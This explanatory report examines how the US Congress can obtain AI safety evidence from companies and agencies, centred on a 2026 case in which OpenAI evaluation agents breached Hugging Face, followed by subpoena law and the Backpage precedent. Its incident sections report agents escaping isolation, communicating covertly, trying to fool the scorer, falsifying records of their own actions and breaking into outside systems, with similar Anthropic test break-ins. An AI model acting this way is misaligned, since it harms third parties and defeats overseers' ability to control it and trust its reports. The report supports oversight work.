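# Congressional oversight of AI safety evidence held by companies and the executive branch

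## What safety evidence exists, and who holds it?

Safety evidence is any record that bears on whether an AI system is dangerous, including test results, incident logs, outside reviews and intelligence reports. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) run most of the tests and keep the records. Agencies of the executive branch, the part of government that answers to the president, run further tests and gather intelligence. The US Congress produces almost none of the evidence it would need for oversight of AI. Oversight is its review of how the government carries out the law and of matters on which Congress might legislate, which now include AI.

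### The Hugging Face incident

In the best-documented example, from July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model set up to take many steps on a computer by itself. OpenAI was running an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. This one measured how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many worked with other agents and reached the internet.

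Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff did not learn until 20 July, after an alert on their own network, that Hugging Face had already replaced some of the login credentials OpenAI's agents had collected. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July and gave this chronology in a technical report on 26 August.

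Much of the new information in the report was unflattering to OpenAI. Agents had been leaving one another notes through an internal software service since May. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found signs that the service had been compromised at the administrator level. They took it offline and applied fixes, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

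A second account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits and read about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, mostly with the help of AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had also experimented on a small scale with falsifying the records of their own actions.

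Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. METR's team, which could read the agents' written reasoning in the transcripts, later concluded that the agents instead seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The review was narrow, however. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and agreed with the researchers on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself encouraged them. The review did not examine anything else, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI was investigating itself. It also excluded the agents' later compromise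 of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July.

The researchers also could not query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them it had closed the model to its own researchers too. They could ask OpenAI for data but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it allowed no more than thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning.

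The importance of these limits is disputed. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) quotes a letter to OpenAI in which Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, objected that "six days of supervised access" for hand-picked investigators did not amount to public release. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, however, and twice invited the researchers back to fill gaps they had pointed out. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. METR's team said that, apart from the places they flag, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

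Both statements can be true, because Hawley is asking a different question, which is when OpenAI knew what its agents were doing and why it let the tests continue. OpenAI itself has given the fullest public account of this. METR's team did not see that account before publication and did not check it, though OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings.

### Developers, evaluators and agencies

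Developers hold by far the most safety evidence. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* lists the records that Hawley requested from OpenAI in September, which make a fair inventory of what such a company keeps: internal policies, training materials, source code, application and moderation logs, communications, incident records and agreements with outside auditors. Developers also hold evaluation results and the internal risk assessments they use to decide whether to release a model.

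Companies have several reasons, some of them good, to keep such records private. A transcript can reveal to competitors how a company trains its models. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it cut details of how it had trained and used the main model in the attack. Releasing transcripts could also compromise security and privacy. The Hugging Face agents collected credentials and copied private files, so a complete set of their transcripts would probably contain other people's data and enough detail to repeat the intrusion.

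Embarrassment and the fear of lawsuits are also reasons to withhold evidence, though no company cites embarrassment. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November 2026. The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper's summary of reporting by NBC News. No court has tested the allegation yet. If it is true, the state's lawyers learned the size of OpenAI's incident log before the public did. OpenAI also retained some of its outside experts "to assist counsel", an arrangement that can allow a company to withhold their work by claiming legal privilege.

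When a passage is blacked out for "IP," outsiders can't easily tell whether the redaction protects a training method or hides a mistake.

Outside evaluators see some of the same records, on the developer's terms. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 raw excerpts of agents' reasoning, and the public version leaves out some of what METR knows. This is partly because of contracts, but METR also depends on good working relationships with companies. Its team wrote that they were aware they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment for the work but accepted computing credits and used an estimated $400,000 worth. An evaluator in this position has reason to be accurate in what it publishes, but also some reason to spare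 the developer when deciding what to leave out. The Decoder reported that METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the worst of them to independent investigation, but companies can still choose whether to do so.

The victim of an incident can also hold evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its own systems before anyone at OpenAI had connected the problems at the two companies. A victim can compile such a record without the developer's cooperation, but it covers only the victim's side. Hugging Face could not tell from its record which model had attacked.

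Executive agencies hold test results, intelligence and company filings. The main tester is a small unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 the unit, then called CAISI, announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all take part voluntarily, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. These results would greatly interest Congress because the testers do not work for the developers.

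In June administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing continued, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported. Agencies have their own reasons to withhold evidence. A finding about a model's skill at cyberattacks may help an attacker, an intelligence report may expose its source, and a developer that shares an unreleased model expects confidentiality. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that some critics fear officials could tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry, after the White House asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

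### Private, classified, hard to interpret

Behind all these motives stand three obstacles, and it helps to keep them apart because each calls for a different remedy.

Evidence is *private* when a company or other non-government holder controls it and does not want to share it. Congress can then bargain for it or try to compel the holder to produce it. Evidence is *classified* when the executive branch restricts it because disclosure could damage national security. Only some people may read it, and a member of Congress who does generally cannot repeat it in public. Evidence is *hard to interpret* when someone can have the complete record and still not know what it means.

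People outside the field probably underrate how hard this evidence is to interpret. Most of the Hugging Face transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR's team could not read them all and gave much of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocuous description, and the AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The model writing the summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. A congressional office that received only the files would have more difficulty, because METR's researchers were specialists and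 could ask OpenAI's staff questions.

A single record can present all three obstacles. Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model, with its safeguards removed, in a classified environment, as its agreements with developers allow. The transcript would contain the developer's trade secrets, be classified and run to millions of tokens. Even if Congress overcame the company's objections, its staff would still need security clearances and a way to interpret the transcript. The Hugging Face records appear to be private and hard to interpret but not classified, so they are a relatively easy case.

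### How Congress asks

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 members and the Senate with 100. Committees and their subcommittees, each responsible for certain subjects, do most of the investigative work. The party with a majority in a chamber runs that chamber's committees. The chair, who is the majority's senior member on a committee, decides what it investigates and whom it hears. The ranking member leads the minority and can object, question witnesses and publicise concerns, but can seldom force the committee to open an inquiry.

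The mildest tool is a letter, which any member of Congress can send but which has no legal force by itself. Hawley, as chair of a Senate subcommittee, sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions and a deadline. Democratic Senator Chris Van Hollen separately called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models' risks, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). A committee can also question a witness in private or hold a public hearing. Its strongest ordinary tool is the subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify.

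Congress used most of these oversight tools in a single week of December 2026, during an inquiry into the chipmaker Nvidia and how restricted AI chips reach China. On Tuesday, leaders of two House committees privately questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. On Wednesday, they privately questioned the company's top lawyer, who, lawmakers said, contradicted him. On Thursday, Huang testified at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, where the chair, Republican Tim Scott, and the ranking member, Democrat Elizabeth Warren, both attacked the company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). AP's *Jensen Huang faces bruising questions over affairs, chip smuggling* reported that Scott also expressed willingness to subpoena members of Nvidia's board. The lawyer's private interview revealed a job request that Huang had not mentioned the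 day before, from a businesswoman whom US officials have linked to a Chinese spy agency.

Republicans held the majority in both chambers throughout 2026, so they chaired the committees. Democrats won both chambers in the 3 November elections, as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported. Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?* gives a later count of 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 258 in the House. When the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, Hawley and Scott will lose their chairs, and Democrats will decide which of the year's unanswered questions to pursue.

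## What can Congress force an AI company to hand over?

A company can decline to answer a letter like Hawley's, but it is legally required to comply with a subpoena. A subpoena can demand almost any record that bears on a law Congress might pass, which for an AI developer includes test results, incident logs and agent transcripts. Trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements do not excuse a company from complying. Time is the greater constraint, because a company that refuses can probably delay for more than a year, and each Congress lasts only two years.

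### Where the power comes from

The Constitution does not explicitly give Congress the power to investigate, but the Supreme Court has inferred it from the power to make laws. The Court reasoned that legislators need to know about the conditions they are legislating on and often have to get that information from others.

The leading case is *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), which grew out of the Teapot Dome scandal, a bribery affair over government oil leases. A Senate committee wanted to know why the attorney general had failed to prosecute certain people, and it ordered his brother, a private citizen, to testify. A lower court sided with the brother because it thought the senators were really putting the attorney general on trial. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the power of inquiry and a means of enforcing it are essential to legislating. Congress could legislate on how the Justice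 Department was run, so the Court presumed that the senators wanted the testimony for that purpose.

Two Supreme Court cases from the 1950s, both about witnesses who refused to answer questions about Communism, show the scope of Congress's power to investigate. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court overturned a contempt conviction, saying that Congress has no general authority to expose people's private affairs and is not "a law enforcement or trial agency". In *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the Court upheld a conviction after weighing the witness's freedom of speech against Congress's need to know. It said the power to investigate extends as far as the power to pass laws and spend money.

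In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an antiwar group tried to stop a Senate subcommittee from obtaining its bank records. The Court refused to block the subpoena because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause shields legislative work from lawsuits. The Court said an investigation may prove unproductive and need not lead to a bill, but its subject must be one "on which legislation could be had".

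The requirement of a legislative purpose rarely restricts an investigation in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Congress could pass a law on how AI developers test their models or report incidents, so an inquiry into either would qualify. An inquiry into an executive's private life that had no connection to any possible law would not qualify.

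Courts also decline to examine legislators' motives, so a company probably can't defend itself against a subpoena by showing that the senator who sent it had already called the company reckless.

### What makes a subpoena valid

A court asked to enforce a subpoena first checks whether the committee had authority to issue it. Each chamber's rules assign subjects to committees, and a committee cannot compel evidence on subjects outside its own. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), the Supreme Court sided with a publisher's secretary who had defied a committee investigating lobbying, because the committee's mandate did not cover attempts to influence the public through books. Committees must also follow their own procedures, and the Court has overturned contempt convictions where they did not. These technicalities matter for AI because several committees claim the subject, so a company's lawyers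 would check whether the committee that issued the subpoena had jurisdiction.

The committee must have a legislative purpose, and its questions must be pertinent to the inquiry. If a witness objects that a question is irrelevant, the committee has to state what it is investigating and how the question relates to it.

Finally, the subpoena must respect constitutional rights, though these give a company limited protection. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonably broad demands, but in *McPhaul v. United States* (1960) the Supreme Court accepted a subpoena for "all records, correspondence, and memoranda" of an organisation on specified subjects. A demand for every agent transcript from one evaluation over three weeks would be much narrower.

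Courts weigh competing interests when a witness raises a First Amendment objection, as in *Barenblatt*, but the Supreme Court has never relied on the First Amendment to strike down a congressional subpoena. An AI developer might argue that its decisions about how its model answers are protected as a kind of editing. That argument would be stronger against questions about a chatbot's political opinions than against a request for security logs.

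The Fifth Amendment allows a person, such as an engineer or chief executive, to refuse to give self-incriminating testimony, but a corporation has no such right. A committee can ask a court to compel the testimony in exchange for immunity, which stops prosecutors from using what the witness says. The request requires a majority vote of the chamber or a two-thirds vote of the committee.

### Objections a developer could raise

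Committees accept that they must respect constitutional rights, but they say they can choose whether to honour the privileges that judges developed for use in court. Most of a developer's likely objections rest on those privileges or on grounds with even less legal standing.

**Trade secrets.** Companies and agencies often cite the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. An official at the Commerce Department's testing centre who holds a developer's results might worry about breaking it. The Act does not cover the developer's own staff, and the Congressional Research Service finds nothing in the Act's history to suggest that Congress meant it to apply to Congress. A committee may still let a company black out its training methods as a concession.

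**Nondisclosure agreements.** Federal courts have held that a private party cannot withhold documents from Congress by citing a law against *public* disclosure, because giving something to a committee does not make it public. A private contract seems to deserve less deference than a law. An evaluator such as METR might be willing to share its notes but afraid of breaking its contract with a developer. A committee can then issue a "friendly subpoena", which lets a willing holder of information show that it had to comply.

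**Attorney-client privilege** protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Committees believe they can override it, but they usually give a valid claim substantial weight. They look at how much the documents matter to the inquiry, whether the information is available elsewhere, whether a court would recognise the claim, and how cooperative the witness has been. The law on whether committees can override the privilege is not settled. In a 2020 case about President Trump's financial records, the Supreme Court remarked that recipients of congressional subpoenas "have long been understood" to keep such privileges. The remark was not binding, and lawyers disagree about what it meant.

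The privilege could plausibly cover analysis by the experts whom OpenAI retained "to assist counsel" after the Hugging Face incident. It seems very unlikely to cover the agents' logs, which computers generated before any lawyer was involved.

**Security risk.** The danger that a transcript could help someone repeat an attack is the most sympathetic reason for refusing, but the manual lists no privilege for information that a private company considers dangerous. A committee can respond by taking the evidence in closed session, accepting redactions, or sending staff to read the material on the company's premises. (Classified records raise separate problems, which a later section covers.)

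**Users' privacy.** The Stored Communications Act may help a developer resist handing over users' communications. It forbids companies that carry or store people's electronic communications from disclosing the contents, with limited exceptions. EFF's *Privacy*, a legal guide from a digital rights group, explains that a subpoena in a civil lawsuit does not override the ban. Police generally need a warrant to get the contents, although they can get some with a lesser order if the customer is given notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)*.

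Just Security's *Congress' Access to Individuals' Private Communications* argues that the Act might well bind Congress too. Congress can limit its own power by statute, and if a statute forbids a disclosure, one committee's subpoena cannot make it lawful. The rulings on public disclosure don't fully answer this argument, because the Act restricts disclosure to anyone outside its exceptions, not just to the public.

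How much this helps a developer depends on which records a committee demands. If it demanded ChatGPT users' conversations, OpenAI could object under the Act, and a court would first have to decide whether a 1986 law about electronic communications covers conversations with a chatbot. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were running in OpenAI's own test, with no customer involved, so the Act would barely apply to most of those transcripts. Some may contain private files that the agents copied from others, but a committee could ask OpenAI to remove those files.

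### Who can issue one

Members of Congress can issue subpoenas only through a committee, which can do so by majority vote. Most House committees also let the chair issue one alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. According to the Congressional Research Service, only two Senate chairs can act without the ranking member's consent: the chair of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations and the chair of its parent, the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Chairs of other Senate committees generally need either that consent or a committee vote.

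These arrangements could change within weeks. Committees adopt new rules at the start of each Congress, typically in January and February, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2015). Three House committees gave their chairs new power to authorise subpoenas in the Congress that began in 2015. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, says the incoming Democratic chairs can already send letters and ask companies to preserve records, and forecasts subpoenas early in 2027. Of the two steps available now, a preservation request may be more urgent for an AI company, which might otherwise routinely delete old logs.

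The recipient of a congressional subpoena generally can't sue to cancel it. The recipient has to refuse to comply, wait for Congress to act, and then raise its objections. Courts are more willing to hear an early challenge when a committee subpoenas a third party for someone else's records. If a committee sought a developer's transcripts from its cloud provider or an outside auditor, the developer could get into court sooner than if the committee had subpoenaed it directly.

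### Three ways to enforce a subpoena

*Inherent contempt* is the oldest enforcement method. The House or Senate votes to have its Sergeant at Arms arrest the witness, then holds a hearing. It can detain the witness until he or she provides the information or that Congress ends. Neither chamber appears to have used this power since the 1930s. Since then, members have mainly used it as a threat, as Senator Sam Ervin did several times during the Watergate investigation.

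*Criminal contempt* rests on two statutes. Under 2 U.S.C. 192, wilfully defying a valid subpoena is a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison and a fine. Under 2 U.S.C. 194, the House or Senate certifies the case to a federal prosecutor, "whose duty it shall be" to bring it before a grand jury. The Justice Department maintains that the prosecutor can still decline to do so.

Prosecutors have declined to pursue contempt cases even when no president had ordered the witness to refuse. The House held Lois Lerner, a former tax official, in contempt in 2014 after she claimed her right against self-incrimination, and the prosecutor later dropped the matter because he thought her claim was valid. *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities* (Garvey, 2021), testimony by a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, points out another weakness, which is that a conviction punishes the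 witness but does not necessarily produce the documents.

In 2027, a Democratic House or Senate would therefore be asking President Trump's Justice Department to prosecute an AI executive. The department might agree, since the executive is not one of its own officials, but a committee could not count on it.

*Civil enforcement* means asking a judge to order compliance. A person who then refuses is defying a court as well as Congress. Under 28 U.S.C. 1365, the Senate can bring such a case in the federal trial court in Washington. The court may decide only whether to enforce the subpoena and cannot rewrite or cancel it. The statute refers to subpoenas to a "natural person", so a Senate committee would be wise to address its demand to a chief executive rather than the company.

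The House has no equivalent statute. It authorises lawsuits by resolution or through the Bipartisan Legal Advisory Group, a panel of its leaders. In litigation over testimony by Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer, a divided appeals court panel held that the House could not bring such a suit without a statute. The court later vacated that opinion as part of a settlement, so it has no force. A well-funded AI company could still make the same argument.

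Court rulings on congressional subpoenas are rare, partly because private businesses usually cannot bear the bad publicity of a contempt proceeding, according to Inside Political Law's *The Senate's District Court Win in the Backpage Subpoena Fight* (2016). The National Law Review expects congressional investigators to turn to companies in 2027 if the Trump administration resists them, because refusing is riskier for a company than for the administration.

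Wilfully false testimony to Congress under oath is perjury. Making a false statement in a committee investigation, even when not under oath, is also a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001, punishable by up to five years in prison. The statute appears to cover private interviews with committee staff. It refers to inquiries under a committee's authority, so it may not cover a misleading reply to a letter from one member acting alone.

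A separate law, 18 U.S.C. 1505, prohibits corruptly obstructing a committee's inquiry, including by hiding, altering or destroying documents. A developer that deleted its agents' logs to keep them from a committee would risk a far heavier penalty than one that openly refused to hand them over. As with contempt, only the Justice Department can prosecute.

### The Backpage case

The best precedent for an AI company that refuses to hand over records is the case of Backpage, a classified advertising website. Users posted their own adverts, including in an "adult" section. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that sex traffickers were using the site and wanted to know how the company screened adverts. A committee investigating an AI developer would similarly want internal records that show whether safeguards work as the company claims.

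According to the trial judge's opinion in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer* (Collyer, 2016), the subcommittee first contacted Backpage on 15 April 2015. The company sent its top lawyer to an interview in June, where she could not or did not answer several important questions. It then ignored the subcommittee's written follow-up questions. On 7 July the subcommittee issued a subpoena covering 41 categories of documents. Backpage replied that the whole demand violated the First Amendment.

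On 1 October the subcommittee withdrew that subpoena and sent a shorter one, with eight categories, to the chief executive, Carl Ferrer. Backpage produced more than 16,800 pages in November, but some 16,300 of them were copies of its replies to police subpoenas. It produced only 65 pages on the three most important requests, and 21 of those were already public. Ferrer skipped a hearing on 19 November.

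The Senate voted 96–0 on 17 March 2016 to authorise a lawsuit, and the subcommittee filed it on 29 March. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled for the Senate on 5 August. She found the legislative purpose obvious because Congress had already passed a law encouraging websites to police themselves and could reasonably ask whether that law worked.

Collyer also rejected the argument that a search would be too much work. Backpage said it had no written policies on its current screening, so anyone who wanted to understand the screening would have to go through hundreds of employees' emails. "So be it," she wrote. An AI developer should not expect poor records of its safety decisions to excuse it from a search.

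Ferrer appealed at once and asked three courts in turn to suspend the order. The Supreme Court refused on 13 September, and he delivered about 110,000 pages that day. He delivered the rest in late November, except for documents he claimed were privileged. The subcommittee held its final hearing on 10 January 2017, published its report with some of Backpage's documents attached, and closed the investigation.

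Ferrer told the trial court only in September 2016 that he was withholding some documents under attorney-client privilege, and Collyer rejected the claim as too late. The appeals court then suspended her order for those documents alone, and the subcommittee finished its work without them. Inside Political Law's *D.C. Circuit Dismisses Major Case Concerning Attorney-Client Privilege, Congressional Investigations* (2017) describes this as a lost chance for a rare ruling on whether Congress can compel such material.

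### What protects a company afterwards

Ferrer wanted the appeals court to make the subcommittee return or destroy his documents, or at least stop publishing them. On 16 May 2017, the court held in *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer* (Tatel, 2017) that it had no power to do so. Courts can order a federal agency to return documents, but the separation of powers and the Speech or Debate Clause prevent them from ordering a congressional committee to do the same, a limit that should concern any company considering handing over sensitive files. Because the court could do nothing for Ferrer, it dismissed the case and, without objection from the Senate, vacated Collyer's rulings. They are not binding, though her reasoning may still persuade another judge.

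Tatel relied on two older cases in which documents had reached Congress unlawfully. In one, from 1995, a paralegal had stolen internal papers of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson and arranged for a House subcommittee to get them. The law firm he had worked for sued him for breach of contract and tried unsuccessfully to subpoena the papers from two congressmen. The decision protected Congress's use of the papers but did not settle whether the paralegal was liable. If an AI lab employee leaked transcripts to a committee in breach of a contract, the decision would probably protect the committee's use of them but leave the employee's liability open.

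After a company has produced documents, its protection is mostly political. House rules generally require a committee majority to vote before anyone releases confidential material received in closed session. A company can also negotiate terms before it hands anything over, but Morrison Foerster tells clients to assume that whatever they give Congress will become public. Tatel left open whether a court could stop a release that broke the law or had nothing to do with legislative work, which gives companies only a narrow possibility of legal protection.

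Tatel's ruling also makes defiance more attractive. A recipient who obeys a court order to comply loses the appeal, as Ferrer did, but can have the objections heard by disobeying and being held in contempt. A developer that believes its transcripts would reveal its training methods, and knows no court can retrieve them, has some reason to risk contempt. A committee that cares more about reading the transcripts than keeping them might have more success if it offers to read them at the company's offices.

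### How long agent logs could take

Suppose a Senate committee organises in early 2027 and subpoenas a developer's agent logs on 1 March. If the developer resists as long as Backpage did and each step takes the same time, the dates would be roughly as follows.

| Step | Backpage | Same pace from 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First subpoena | 7 July 2015 | 1 March 2027 |
| Narrower subpoena to the chief executive | 1 October 2015 | Late May 2027 |
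| Lawsuit filed | 29 March 2016 | Late November 2027 |
| Judge orders compliance | 5 August 2016 | Late March 2028 |
| First large delivery | 13 September 2016 | Early May 2028 |
| Last documents not claimed as privileged | Late November 2016 | Late July 2028 |
| Final hearing and report | 10 January 2017 | Early September 2028 |
| Appeals court decision | 16 May 2017 | Early January 2029 |

At this pace, the committee would have the logs about five months before the next Congress ends on 3 January 2029, or about eight months before if it skipped the overbroad first attempt. A fair estimate for a contested demand is therefore 14 to 17 months from subpoena to full delivery, excluding privileged material. The estimate is weak because it rests on one case, but there are few others to use. House suits against executive officials have taken much longer, from 19 months to about seven years, and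 Garvey suggests that cases against private citizens may move faster.

An AI case could move faster than the Backpage case. Backpage had to search old emails, whereas OpenAI has already assembled many of the relevant transcripts, since METR's team read about 1,300 of them. A determined committee could also go to court sooner. Almost six months passed between the subcommittee's second subpoena and the lawsuit, longer than the 129 days the court took to rule.

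Other things could slow enforcement, and they seem at least as likely. A large AI company would raise its privilege claims at the start, with a list of the documents they cover, so a judge could not dismiss them as late. It would also have a serious argument about other people's data in the logs. The timetable above depends on the courts' refusal to suspend the order while Ferrer appealed. If they had suspended it in full, the subcommittee would have had to wait for the appeals court. The same interval, counted from March 2027, would end a few days after the Congress does. A House committee would also face a dispute over whether it can sue at all.

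The end of a Congress matters most for the House, because its subpoenas lapse then, while the Senate regards itself as a continuing body. The Senate's Backpage inquiry ran a week into a new Congress and survived because the same two senators, Republican Rob Portman and Democrat Claire McCaskill, still led the subcommittee and still wanted the answer. At the pace of the Backpage inquiry, a committee that spent most of 2027 on letters and negotiation and issued its subpoena only in October would receive the last of the logs between December 2028 and March 2029.

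## What have AI companies given Congress when asked?

As far as public reporting shows, by early December 2026 no congressional committee had subpoenaed an AI developer over that year's security incidents. Members sent letters and invitations instead, and each company decided how much information to provide. OpenAI and Anthropic answered some questions in writing and pointed to material they had already published. Neither is known to have given Congress its agents' raw activity logs.

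### Before 2026

Members of Congress were writing to AI companies about safety well before the Hugging Face incident. On 22 July 2024, after reports of problems at OpenAI, five senators sent the company questions to answer by 13 August. According to CryptoSlate's *US lawmakers demand clarity on OpenAI safety practices in joint letter*, they asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. The senators would have needed OpenAI's internal computing records to check its answer.

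In 2025, Sen. Hawley was investigating chatbots and children as chair of a Judiciary subcommittee. He demanded Meta's records on chatbots that held "romantic" conversations with children (Sen. Hawley's office, *‘Kids Deserve Protection’*, 2025). A month later, he demanded documents from other large technology companies (Sen. Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

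The House Homeland Security Committee invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two other executives to testify at a hearing in December 2025. The committee was acting on Anthropic's own report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model in a cyber-espionage campaign. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, wrote that the case showed what such attackers could do "even when providers maintain strong safeguards", according to the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*.

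### The requests of 2026

Members made at least nine requests to AI developers between the end of July and the end of September 2026, most of them about the Hugging Face incident.

| Date | Who asked, and whom | Position of the asker | Request and deadline | Publicly known result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Ogles and Ramirez to OpenAI | Chair and ranking member of a House subcommittee | A briefing, as soon as possible | No public account of a briefing |
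| 10 August | Casar and 28 others to OpenAI | House members in the minority | 23 questions and public release of logs, by 24 August | Partial reply on 31 August, no logs |
| 10 August | Casar and 21 others to Anthropic | House members in the minority | 17 questions and public release of logs, by 24 August | Partial reply on 24 August, no logs |
| 2 September | Casar to both companies | House member in the minority | Full answers, by 15 September | No public reply known |
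| 9 September | Blumenthal to OpenAI | Senator in the minority | 7 questions, by 24 September | No public reply known |
| 9 September | Hawley to OpenAI | Chair of a Senate subcommittee | 16 questions and many categories of documents, by 1 October | A statement to the press |
| 10 September | Van Hollen to OpenAI | Senator in the minority | Immediate access for federal cybersecurity agencies | The same statement |
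| Late September | Hawley to OpenAI's chief executive | Chair of a Senate subcommittee | Testimony on 30 September | Declined |
| End of September | Khanna to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | Ranking member of a House select committee | Data on attempts to steal model weights | No immediate comment |

The companies may have given Congress more in private. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties in both chambers (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), but nobody has published what OpenAI said in them.

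The first and most modest request came from the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez. They asked how the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and why the company seemingly failed to notice at the time. Their letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, requested no documents. A briefing is quick and lets staff ask follow-up questions, but it leaves them with only their notes.

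### What OpenAI and Anthropic told Casar

Casar asked for much more but had less authority. He and his co-signers were Democrats in a Republican House, so they could not call a hearing. They wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson on the same day to ask for open hearings with the heads of AI companies. The Next Web called Johnson the gatekeeper and saw no sign that day that he had acted on the request.

In the letter to OpenAI, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), the members asked for a timeline of the incident, the identity of each model involved, and each model's classification under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. They also asked about events beyond the one involving Hugging Face, including how many times in the past year a model inside OpenAI had acted outside its authorised limits and how many of those events the company had disclosed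 to anyone.

The letter to Anthropic was about different incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The first break-in was in April. A misunderstanding with an outside evaluator, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not. Anthropic blamed the test set-up rather than the models' values because, it said, the models believed the internet they could see was simulated.

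The members challenged that explanation in their most technical question. Anthropic's evidence appeared to be the models' written reasoning, but the company had found in its own research that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. In the letter, which Rep. Casar's office also published, the members asked whether Anthropic had examined the models' internal activity or rerun the tests under changed conditions and, if not, why transcripts alone were good enough.

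Anthropic met the deadline and OpenAI replied a week late. Casar's office posted both replies with its announcement, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), which said that neither met the standard he had asked for. His follow-up letters describe the replies in detail, but from his own critical point of view.

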